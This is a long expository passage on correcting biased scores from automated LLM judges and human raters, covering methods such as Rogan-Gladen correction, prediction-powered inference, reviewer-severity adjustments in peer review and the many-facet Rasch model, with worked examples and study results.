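Suppose β is 2 and the judge's confidence in the first answer is 0.88, which is a score of 2. Without features, the human score is 1 and the corrected confidence is 0.73. If the first answer is one standard deviation longer and γ for length is −0.5, the human score is 1.25 and the corrected confidence is 0.78. For ties or five-point ratings, the model adds cutoffs that divide the human score into ordered levels.

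With two possible verdicts and no features, Bridge is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1/β. It therefore needs few labels in this form, but it can add resolution only with features.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on Chatbot Arena votes and on BigGen Bench, where people rate single answers on a five-point scale. They fitted the simple form on 20 to 320 labels, and it consistently improved accuracy, calibration and log loss over the uncorrected judges. It also matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression on the judges' probabilities, and its advantage was clearest on BigGen Bench.

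Bridge can also test whether a suspected bias exists, because it gives a margin of error for each γ. With features included, all six judges valued bold text more and creativity less than Chatbot Arena users did. They also valued length less than people did, on both datasets. If that is right, length control would push these judges in the wrong direction. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They suggest that their result differs from Dubois and colleagues' because they analysed individual comparisons instead of rankings of whole systems. They also warn that removing a feature that both people and judges value can widen the gap between them.

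These estimates depend on the model being roughly right. If an important feature is missing, its effect may appear in γ as the effect of another feature that tends to occur with it. The estimates also come from existing answers, not from experiments that changed one feature at a time, so they don't show that length itself caused the difference. On technical questions the gaps were not statistically significant, although the smaller sample may explain that.

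CaLLM suits developers who have thousands of labels and suspect biases they can't name, while Bridge suits those with a few dozen labels and a short list of biases to check for. Both usually treat people's choices as the truth, so they reproduce any biases in those choices. In PKU, for example, people marked separately which answer was safer and which was more helpful, but the CaLLM tests used only the helpfulness label. Where the two labels conflict, correcting a judge with that label would move it towards the more helpful but less safe answer.

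## Correcting total scores from automated judges

A model's score on a test depends only on how many of its answers an automated judge passes, so developers can correct the score without finding out which verdicts are wrong. To do this, they need the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of incorrect answers it fails.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct. It passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, so the model scores 60% although its true accuracy is 50%. Marking more answers wouldn't help, because the judge would pass about 60% of those too. The error depends on how good the model is:

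| True accuracy | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the judge passes | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. At exactly 75%, the score is right because the judge fails as many correct answers as it passes incorrect ones. The judge shrinks differences between models, so a gain of 25 points in true accuracy raises the score by only 15. The shrinking factor is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.6 here.

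### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let θ be the true accuracy and p the share of answers that the judge passes. Every passed answer is either correct and recognised as such, or incorrect and missed:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × J + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applies it to automated judges. The method estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its marks with people's labels of the same answers as correct or incorrect. It treats the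 human labels as the truth.

The correction does not identify which 150 of the 600 passed answers are incorrect. If developers use the same sensitivity and specificity for several models, it also preserves the models' ranking, much as temperature scaling preserves the ranking of answers.

J measures the judge's discrimination. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, AUROC equals (1 + J) / 2, so a J of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. A judge can be lenient or harsh on average and still have a high J, in which case the formula can remove nearly all the error. If J is low, the judge's verdicts contain little information for the formula to use.

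### The margin of error

The corrected score has three sources of error: the choice of answers the judge marked, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(A + B + C) / J

- A = p(1 − p) / n, where n is the number of answers that only the judge marked.
- B = (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀, where m₀ is the number of labelled incorrect answers.
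- C = θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁, where m₁ is the number of labelled correct answers.

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the example gives 50% plus or minus 10 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 60% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels, while the corrected one contained it about 95% of the time. If the judge marked an unlimited number of answers, A would disappear, but the margin would narrow only to 9 points because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

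Dividing by J makes the corrected score less precise when the judge is weak. The judge's scores span a range only J times as wide as the range of true accuracy. The correction restores the full range, but it also magnifies every error in the three estimates. If J falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the rest stays about the same, the margin of error doubles.

Correcting a score can therefore make it less accurate. If the model's true accuracy were 70%, the example judge would pass 72% of its answers, only 2 points too high. The corrected score would be right on average but typically about 5 points off in any one study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner that found the same problem in disease screening.

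Developers can narrow the margin by labelling more answers of the kind that contributes most to it. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for fairly accurate judges:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

When the judge passes 60% of answers, the rule divides 200 labels almost evenly, with 107 for incorrect answers and 93 for correct ones. When the judge passes 40%, the true accuracy is about 17%, and the rule assigns 144 labels to incorrect answers and 56 to correct ones. Specificity matters more here because most answers are incorrect. The rule reduces the margin to 11.8 points, from 13.6 with an even split. Developers can start with about ten labels of each kind to get rough values for the formula. They also need a way to choose how many correct and incorrect answers to include, which is easier with an existing labelled collection than with new answers.

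Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated the win rates of six models, using a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

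The same method works for grades, using a table that shows how often the judge gives each grade to work that deserves a given grade. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers, the judge overused the middle ones. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when 250 deserved it. The correction lowered the figure to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

### Adding judge scores to human labels

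Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels instead. People label a random sample of the model's own answers, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of its accuracy. The judge's verdicts then remove some of the noise:

estimate = h + λ × (p − p′)

Here h is the share of the sample that people mark as correct, p′ is the share of the sample that the judge passes, and p is the share of all the other answers that the judge passes. Suppose people mark 54% of 200 answers as correct, and the judge passes 63% of those 200 but only 60% of another 1,000. The difference between the judge's two pass rates suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many correct answers. The judge's leniency doesn't affect this difference, because it raises p and p′ equally.

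The original method sets λ to 1, so the estimate is 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51. *PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, instead chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For the example judge, that λ is about 0.52, so the estimate is 0.54 − 0.52 × 0.03 ≈ 0.52. As J approaches 0, λ does too, and the method ends up using only the human labels.

The next table compares the 95% margins, calculated from the variance formulas, for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. Each method uses 200 human labels, and the last two also use 1,000 answers marked only by the judge.

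| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | J | Human labels only | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±6.9 points | ±4.8 | ±4.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±6.9 | ±10.6 | ±5.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | ±6.9 | ±24.3 | ±6.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | ±6.9 | ±75.6 | ±6.9 |

With a J of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can mark unlimited answers, the correction does better only when both are above about 85% for a model with 50% accuracy, or above about 93% for a model with 90% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction does better depends on the task as well as the judge.

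PPI++ is safer because a bad judge can do little harm. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method stays valid even if the judge is wrong in ways nobody has modelled, and that in large samples its estimate never has a higher variance than one from the labels alone. But the benefit can be small. In the table, 200 labels are worth about 615 with a judge whose J is 0.9, but only 216 with one whose J is 0.3. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice. It attributes this mainly to using one λ for all cases, when a judge may be reliable on some and poor on others.

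PPI++ assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled and test sets, so the labelled set can contain a different share of correct answers. Lee and colleagues simulated a model with a true accuracy of 50% and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. With the example judge, the original form of PPI would give estimates from 40% to 60% across that range, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate would average 50%.

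### One correction for two models

This advantage suggests a way to save money. Developers could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, on one model's answers, and use them to correct the scores of every other model. Fiedler studied what happens when they compare two models this way. The specificity terms cancel, which leaves

corrected difference = (p₁ − p₂) / J

The corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. If the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the corrected scores do too, by a larger margin. PPI++ does not avoid this problem if it has to rely on labels from another model. Fiedler proves that the only λ that removes the bias in that case is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

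Raw scores can rank two models in the wrong order if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the example judge passes only 80% of model X's correct answers, perhaps because X explains them in an unusual way, but 90% of model Y's. X's true accuracy is 55% and Y's is 50%. The judge passes 57.5% of X's answers overall and 60% of Y's, so X appears to be 2.5 points behind. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates for Y widens that gap to 4.2 points, although X is really 5 points ahead.

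Fiedler simulated pairs of models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, J differed by 0.05 between the models and its overall level varied. The shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate levels of J, and more often still as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for the weaker model and rose progressively above that for the stronger one. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% in the first set and was comparatively stable in the second.

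### A reversed result in biology

Fiedler then tested the methods by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key shows which model is really better. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions served as the labelled set.

On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so Mistral Large may have been unable to tell Gemma 3's good reasoning from its bad. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

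| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw scores and the shared correction put Qwen ahead under both judges, with intervals that clearly excluded the true difference. The shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers, and dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the table. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections also gave negative estimates, but their intervals were too wide to support a conclusion.

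PPI++ found the right winner with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it put Gemma 3's lead far too high, and one of its two intervals missed the true value. With twice as many labels, the estimates were still too high, at 14.2 and 13.3 points, and both intervals missed. This could be partly chance, because PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when the judge is nearly useless, and Gemma 3's lead may have been larger on those. The results for the two judges don't confirm each other, because both rest on the same labelled questions.

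The difference between two raw scores can also be accurate by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's as correct, when the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. It overestimated both models by about 39 points, so the raw difference of 2.5 points was close to the true difference of 2.6. The shared correction increased the difference to 12.6 points.

### Fiedler's two checks

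Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is to estimate J for each model, with a confidence interval. If J is low, any corrected estimate is doubtful, and switching to another formula is not enough to fix it. The second is to estimate the difference in J between the models. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, this is a strong warning against using one correction for both. In biology, the difference for Mistral Large was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), so the second check would have revealed the problem in advance.

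Passing the checks doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. Under both judges, J was moderate and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge and 5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. Separate PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth.

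The second check can also miss differences in how the judge treats each model, because J adds sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on one model's answers, and 0.90 and 0.70 on another's. J is 0.6 for both, but the judge is more lenient towards the first model. If both models are 50% accurate, correcting both scores with the second model's rates puts the first about 8 points ahead. Something similar happened on engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen, a clear difference, but the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction turned a true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Fiedler also advises reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, and comparing them separately would have revealed this problem.

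Both checks require labels for every model, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling. Fiedler suggests that once developers have shown that a judge is stable across a set of models, they can share the correction in later tests of those models. Otherwise, PPI++ with separate labels is the most reliable method in the study.

### Judges with almost no information

Some tasks are so hard that even the best available judges have a J near zero. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Its 92 pairs were all chosen because a researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident after discussing them with a colleague. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude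 Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

If a judge is equally accurate whichever proposal is better, J is twice its accuracy minus 1. That makes J about 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable 5. The margin on Fable 5's accuracy is about 10 points, so its J could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

Suppose a laboratory used Fable 5 to compare two sources of proposals, and experts would prefer the first source 60% of the time but Fable 5 only 52%. The Rogan-Gladen correction turns 52% back into 60%. However, if the laboratory estimated Fable 5's errors from 46 labelled pairs of each kind, the margin of error would be about 51 points, giving an interval from 9% to 100%, however many new pairs Fable 5 judged.

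When J is exactly 0, the judge prefers the first source equally often however good it is, so no correction can recover a difference in quality from the judge's verdicts. The formula divides by zero, and PPI++ would set λ to 0 and ignore the judge.

Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A judge that reliably scored below chance would be useful, because developers could reverse its verdicts. But with 92 pairs, a score must be below about 40% to be unlikely by chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. The pairs also reuse 50 proposals, which makes the scores noisier.

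Changing what the judge reads, or how long it reasons, can add information that correcting its scores cannot. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

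## Correcting human raters for severity and leniency

The last two sections mostly treated people's labels as correct, but people differ in how generously they score. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than others would for the same work, and leniency is the opposite. If a severe rater scores one system's answers and a lenient rater scores another's, the second system can look better even if its answers are no better.

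The simplest model of a score has three parts:

score = quality of the work + rater's offset + noise

The offset is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The noise covers everything specific to that rater judging that piece of work, such as a misreading or an unusual taste. A fuller model also multiplies quality by a separate number for each rater, because some raters use the whole scale and others stay near the middle.

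### How much of the error is severity?

The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference where several reviewers score each paper. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference, and in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) they fitted the three-part model to about 6,000 scores from that year, each on a ten-point scale.

| Part of the score | Variance | Relative to quality |
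|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.28 | 1 |
| Reviewer's offset | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Noise | 1.27 | 0.99 |

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) gives the last ratio as 1.01. Either way, the noise is about five times as large as the offsets, so correcting for severity removes the smaller error. With three reviewers per paper, the average squared error of the mean score is (0.24 + 1.27) / 3 = 0.50. Removing every offset perfectly would lower it to 0.42, but adding a fourth reviewer without any correction would lower it to 0.38.

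The conference also sent 170 papers to two separate committees, and 166 of the papers completed both reviews. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of these, or 26%. The second committee accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that the first accepted. The chairs had already corrected the scores for reviewers' offsets, so severity can't explain much of the disagreement. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports 23% disagreement in a 2021 repeat of the experiment.

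The true noise may be even larger than the table suggests. The variances imply a correlation of 0.50 between single reviews and 0.75 between averages of three independent reviews. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, which Cortes and Lawrence consider consistent with 0.50, although that figure applies to single reviews. One possible explanation for the low correlation is that reviewers of the same paper influence each other, so their errors don't cancel out.

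Some of this "noise" is legitimate disagreement, which Cortes and Lawrence call subjective opinion. They warn against trying to eliminate it, because committees that always agree can make the same mistake every time.

Offsets matter more in some other settings. In 2022, Goldberg and colleagues asked NeurIPS participants to rate the quality of reviews. The variance of the offsets was 0.43 to 0.46 times the variance in quality for most groups of raters, and 0.78 times for authors rating reviews of their own papers. The noise was also larger, at 1.47 times the variance in quality.

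### How standardising can erase quality

The usual correction for severity is to standardise each rater's scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Standardising each rater's scores gives every rater the same mean and standard deviation. If one reviewer gives three strong papers 8, 8.5 and 9, and another gives three weak papers 4, 4.5 and 5, the means are 8.5 and 4.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so both sets become −1, 0 and 1. The best weak paper now ranks above two of the strong ones. If the two reviewers were equally severe, standardising has erased a real difference of four points.

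However, the same six scores could come from equally good papers that went to a lenient reviewer and a severe one. Standardising would then be right, but there is no way to tell from the scores which is the case.

Assigning papers at random prevents some reviewers from systematically getting better papers than others, but small batches still differ by chance. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 had about four papers each. With the variances in the table, the offset would contribute 0.24 to the variance of a reviewer's mean score, the quality of the papers 0.32 and noise another 0.32. Subtracting the whole mean would therefore remove more variation due to quality than variation due to severity.

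Partial pooling gives a better estimate of the offset. It subtracts only part of the gap between the reviewer's mean and the overall mean. With these variances, k in the earlier formula for small groups is 10.6, so the share to subtract for four papers is 4 / (4 + 10.6), or 27%.

The table shows the resulting correlation between a single review score and the paper's quality, calculated from the same variances for random assignment. If the offsets were known perfectly, the correlation would be 0.71.

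| Papers per reviewer | No correction | Whole mean subtracted | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Subtracting a reviewer's whole mean from their scores does harm when each reviewer has fewer than about 12 papers. Conference reviewers typically have between one and six, according to *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022). This may be why John Langford, who chaired the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

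Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further risk, because three or four scores give a very rough estimate of how widely a reviewer spreads scores. Scores of 8, 8.5 and 9 and scores of 4, 6.5 and 9 both become −1, 0 and 1. A reviewer who happened to receive three similar papers would therefore appear to have seen large differences between them.

Conferences assign papers by expertise, not at random. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) audits differences between whole research areas. If one area's papers score higher on average, their reviewers could be more lenient or the papers could be better. Standardising the scores assumes that the reviewers are more lenient.

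Ding and colleagues suggest estimating a reviewer's severity from their scores at other conferences, which would provide more data. They also point out that any correction for severity can compromise reviewers' anonymity. If a conference publishes its scores and accepts a paper over a higher-scoring one, an observer who knows which reviewers are lenient may work out who reviewed which paper. They propose randomising some decisions to protect reviewers' identities, but the conference then accepts the worse paper more often.

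### Linking raters through shared items

Asking raters to score some of the same work makes it possible to separate severity from quality. Suppose both reviewers in the example also score two shared papers. If both give them 6 and 7, the reviewers are equally severe, and the first did receive better papers. If the first gives 6 and 7 but the second gives 2 and 3, the second is four points more severe. Adding four points to the second reviewer's other scores turns 4, 4.5 and 5 into 8, 8.5 and 9, so the two sets of papers are equally good.

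If scores contained no noise, one shared paper would be enough to find the offset between two reviewers, but two would be needed if the reviewers also spread their scores differently. Suppose the first reviewer gives the shared papers 6 and 8, and the second gives them 3 and 4. One point from the second reviewer then equals two from the first, so the second reviewer's 4, 4.5 and 5 become 8, 9 and 10 on the first reviewer's scale.

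Least-squares calibration extends this reasoning to any number of reviewers. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, assume that reviewer j gives paper i the score

yᵢⱼ = fⱼ(xᵢ + εᵢⱼ)

where xᵢ is the paper's quality, εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's error in perceiving it, and fⱼ is a function that turns perceived quality into a score. The method searches for the qualities and functions that reproduce all the scores with the smallest total of squared errors. The organisers choose the kind of function in advance. A straight line covers offset and spread, while a function that merely has to increase covers almost any habit. The more flexible choice can also fit noise, as isotonic regression can.

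For reviewers whose scores are a straight-line function of paper quality, without noise, Tan and colleagues prove exactly when the method recovers every paper's quality, up to the choice of zero and unit. Their test starts with each reviewer as a separate group and repeatedly merges any two groups that have at least two papers in common. Recovery is possible if this produces a group that has reviewed every paper. A reviewer who shares one paper with Ann and a different one with Bob can't join either alone, but can join once Ann and Bob have merged. Real scores contain noise, so reliable estimates need more overlap than this minimum. On simulated scores, the method chose the best papers more accurately than ranking by average score did.

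### The many-facet Rasch model

Ratings on a scale such as 1 to 7 have fixed ends, so a severe rater can't always lower a score by the same number of points. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers have used since the late 1980s, avoids this by placing severity on a log-odds scale:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade below. The other terms are:

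- θ, the quality of the work
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency
- ρ, the rater's severity
- τₖ, the threshold between grades k − 1 and k

Suppose θ − δ − τₖ is 1. When choosing between the two grades, a rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher one 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. Severity shifts the log-odds like the constant b in Platt scaling, but each rater has a separate value.

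Some versions also give each rater separate thresholds. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middle grades to a wide range of quality, a habit called centrality. A program estimates all the terms together from the ratings, which requires shared items for the same reason that least-squares calibration does.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers, on four seven-point scales. T5, which was trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback outranked T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received scores from a severe rater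 who also used the middle of the scale unusually often.

The change in the ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to each source because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so differences between them may not reflect quality. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept, and it is more convincing as a way to find raters who need retraining.

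### Do scores contain more than rankings?

When raters' scales differ in unknown ways, keeping only the order in which each rater placed the work discards useful information. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming only that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. Many researchers have recommended keeping only the order, which seems safer than using the scores.

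The basic case has two papers and two reviewers, each randomly assigned one of the papers. Rankings are useless here because neither reviewer has compared the papers. Choosing the paper with the higher score can also be no better than tossing a coin. Suppose papers have a quality between 0 and 1, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score. The second reviewer's paper then always gets the higher score, but it is the better paper only half the time.

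Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with the difference d between the scores, such as

½ × [1 + d / (1 + d)]

Suppose the papers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule chooses correctly 80% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The difference is smaller, so the rule chooses the wrong paper only 67% of the time. Overall, it is right 57% of the time.

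This works for any pair of increasing scales. If we subtract the worse paper's score from the better paper's under each of the two possible assignments, the two differences add up to the first reviewer's gap between the papers plus the second's. Both gaps are positive, so if one assignment puts the worse paper ahead, the other must put the better paper ahead by more. Wang and Shah extend the idea to reviewers who each score two papers out of a larger set. If every true order is equally likely, their method beats any method that uses only rankings.

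This robustness reduces accuracy when the reviewers are calibrated. In a simulation of the basic case, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss when both reviewers reported true quality, and about 9% fewer when one of them added 1. Choosing the higher score would make no errors in the first case and do no better than a coin toss in the second. The rule's gains are small and it sometimes rejects the higher-scoring paper at random, so it is more useful as a proof that scores contain extra information than as a method for selecting conference papers.

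### Asking reviewers to predict other reviewers' scores

None of these methods can correct a bias that all raters share, because they measure only differences between raters. Goldberg and colleagues demonstrated such a bias with 458 participants. They padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, from an average of 268 words to 755. On a seven-point scale, the padded versions scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73.

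Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, try to correct shared biases by asking reviewers two questions: whether they would accept the paper, and how likely another reviewer is to accept it. If a long proof impresses everyone, the reviewers should expect it to impress other people too. The method therefore rewards papers that receive more votes than their reviewers' predictions imply:

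score = (share who accept − q) / √[q(1 − q)(a − r)]

The expected share q equals r / (r + 1 − a), where a is the average prediction among reviewers who accept the paper and r is the average among those who reject it.

Suppose two papers each receive two votes to accept and one to reject. For the first, a is 0.6 and r is 0.4, so q is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. For the second, a is 0.8 and r is 0.6, so q is 0.75 and the score is −0.43. The second paper scores lower because it did worse than its reviewers expected.

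The denominator corrects for careless reviewing. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of voting on a superficial feature instead of the paper's merits, the numerator and denominator both shrink by 40%, and the score stays the same on average. The formula needs at least one vote of each kind, so it can't rank two papers that every reviewer accepts.

The method needs no record of each reviewer's past scores, but it makes strong assumptions. Reviewers must report honestly, calculate probabilities perfectly and take the bias into account in their predictions. The bias must also affect every reviewer of a paper equally, which rules out the personal severity that the other methods correct. It isn't clear that people who overrate a padded review would predict that others will do the same.

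### Language models and people on one severity scale

The same measurements work for automated judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which people had already marked out of 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Despite this 219-point range, all 12 models' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. A developer who chose a judge by correlation alone would not know how severe it was.

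On four sets of English essays, two trained people differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, while the models differed by 15% to 33%. Severity also explained more of the disagreement among models grading Portuguese essays (42% of the variance that didn't come from the essays and their topics) than among NeurIPS reviewers (16%). Correcting these offsets is therefore more worthwhile for a panel of models than for human raters.

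Subtracting a rater's average offset still leaves most of the error. Sunkavalli did this for each model, estimating the offset from 100 essays with human marks, and the typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 160. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. Fitting a straight line lowered it to 154, but a more flexible correction overfitted and lowered it only to 178. Asking a model to mark the same essay again made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

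The remaining errors can change whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its offset cut this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

A model's severity also changes with the circumstances:

- **Quality of the work.** On two of the four English sets, the models were more severe towards strong essays than weak ones. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse.
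- **Instructions.** Rewording the marking guide barely changed the models' order of severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), a change of scoring protocol moved four models' average scores by 22 to 46 points out of 100.
- **Version.** All five changes of version that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points fewer than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched between them would see a large decline in writing that never happened.

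New versions changed agreement with people in at least four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that they would change severity but not agreement. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

Language models don't always differ greatly from people in how severely they rate. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch study presented in April 2026, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English test.

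Sunkavalli also tested for halo effects, in which a general impression of an essay influences the separate marks for criteria such as grammar and argument. The planned comparison suggested that models had larger halo effects than people, but it used different essays and criteria for each group. When models and people marked the same essays on the same criteria, no model had a larger effect than the more affected of the two trained people. Sunkavalli leaves open whether models are worse than people. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the effect in the six cheaper models tested.

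Correcting each rater by a single offset can also leave differences between topics in place. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine language models on a hate-speech scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. They define a severe rater as one who needs more convincing that a comment is hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. But given their overall severity, they were generally more reluctant than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. All nine were also more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less likely to rate comments about gay people that way.

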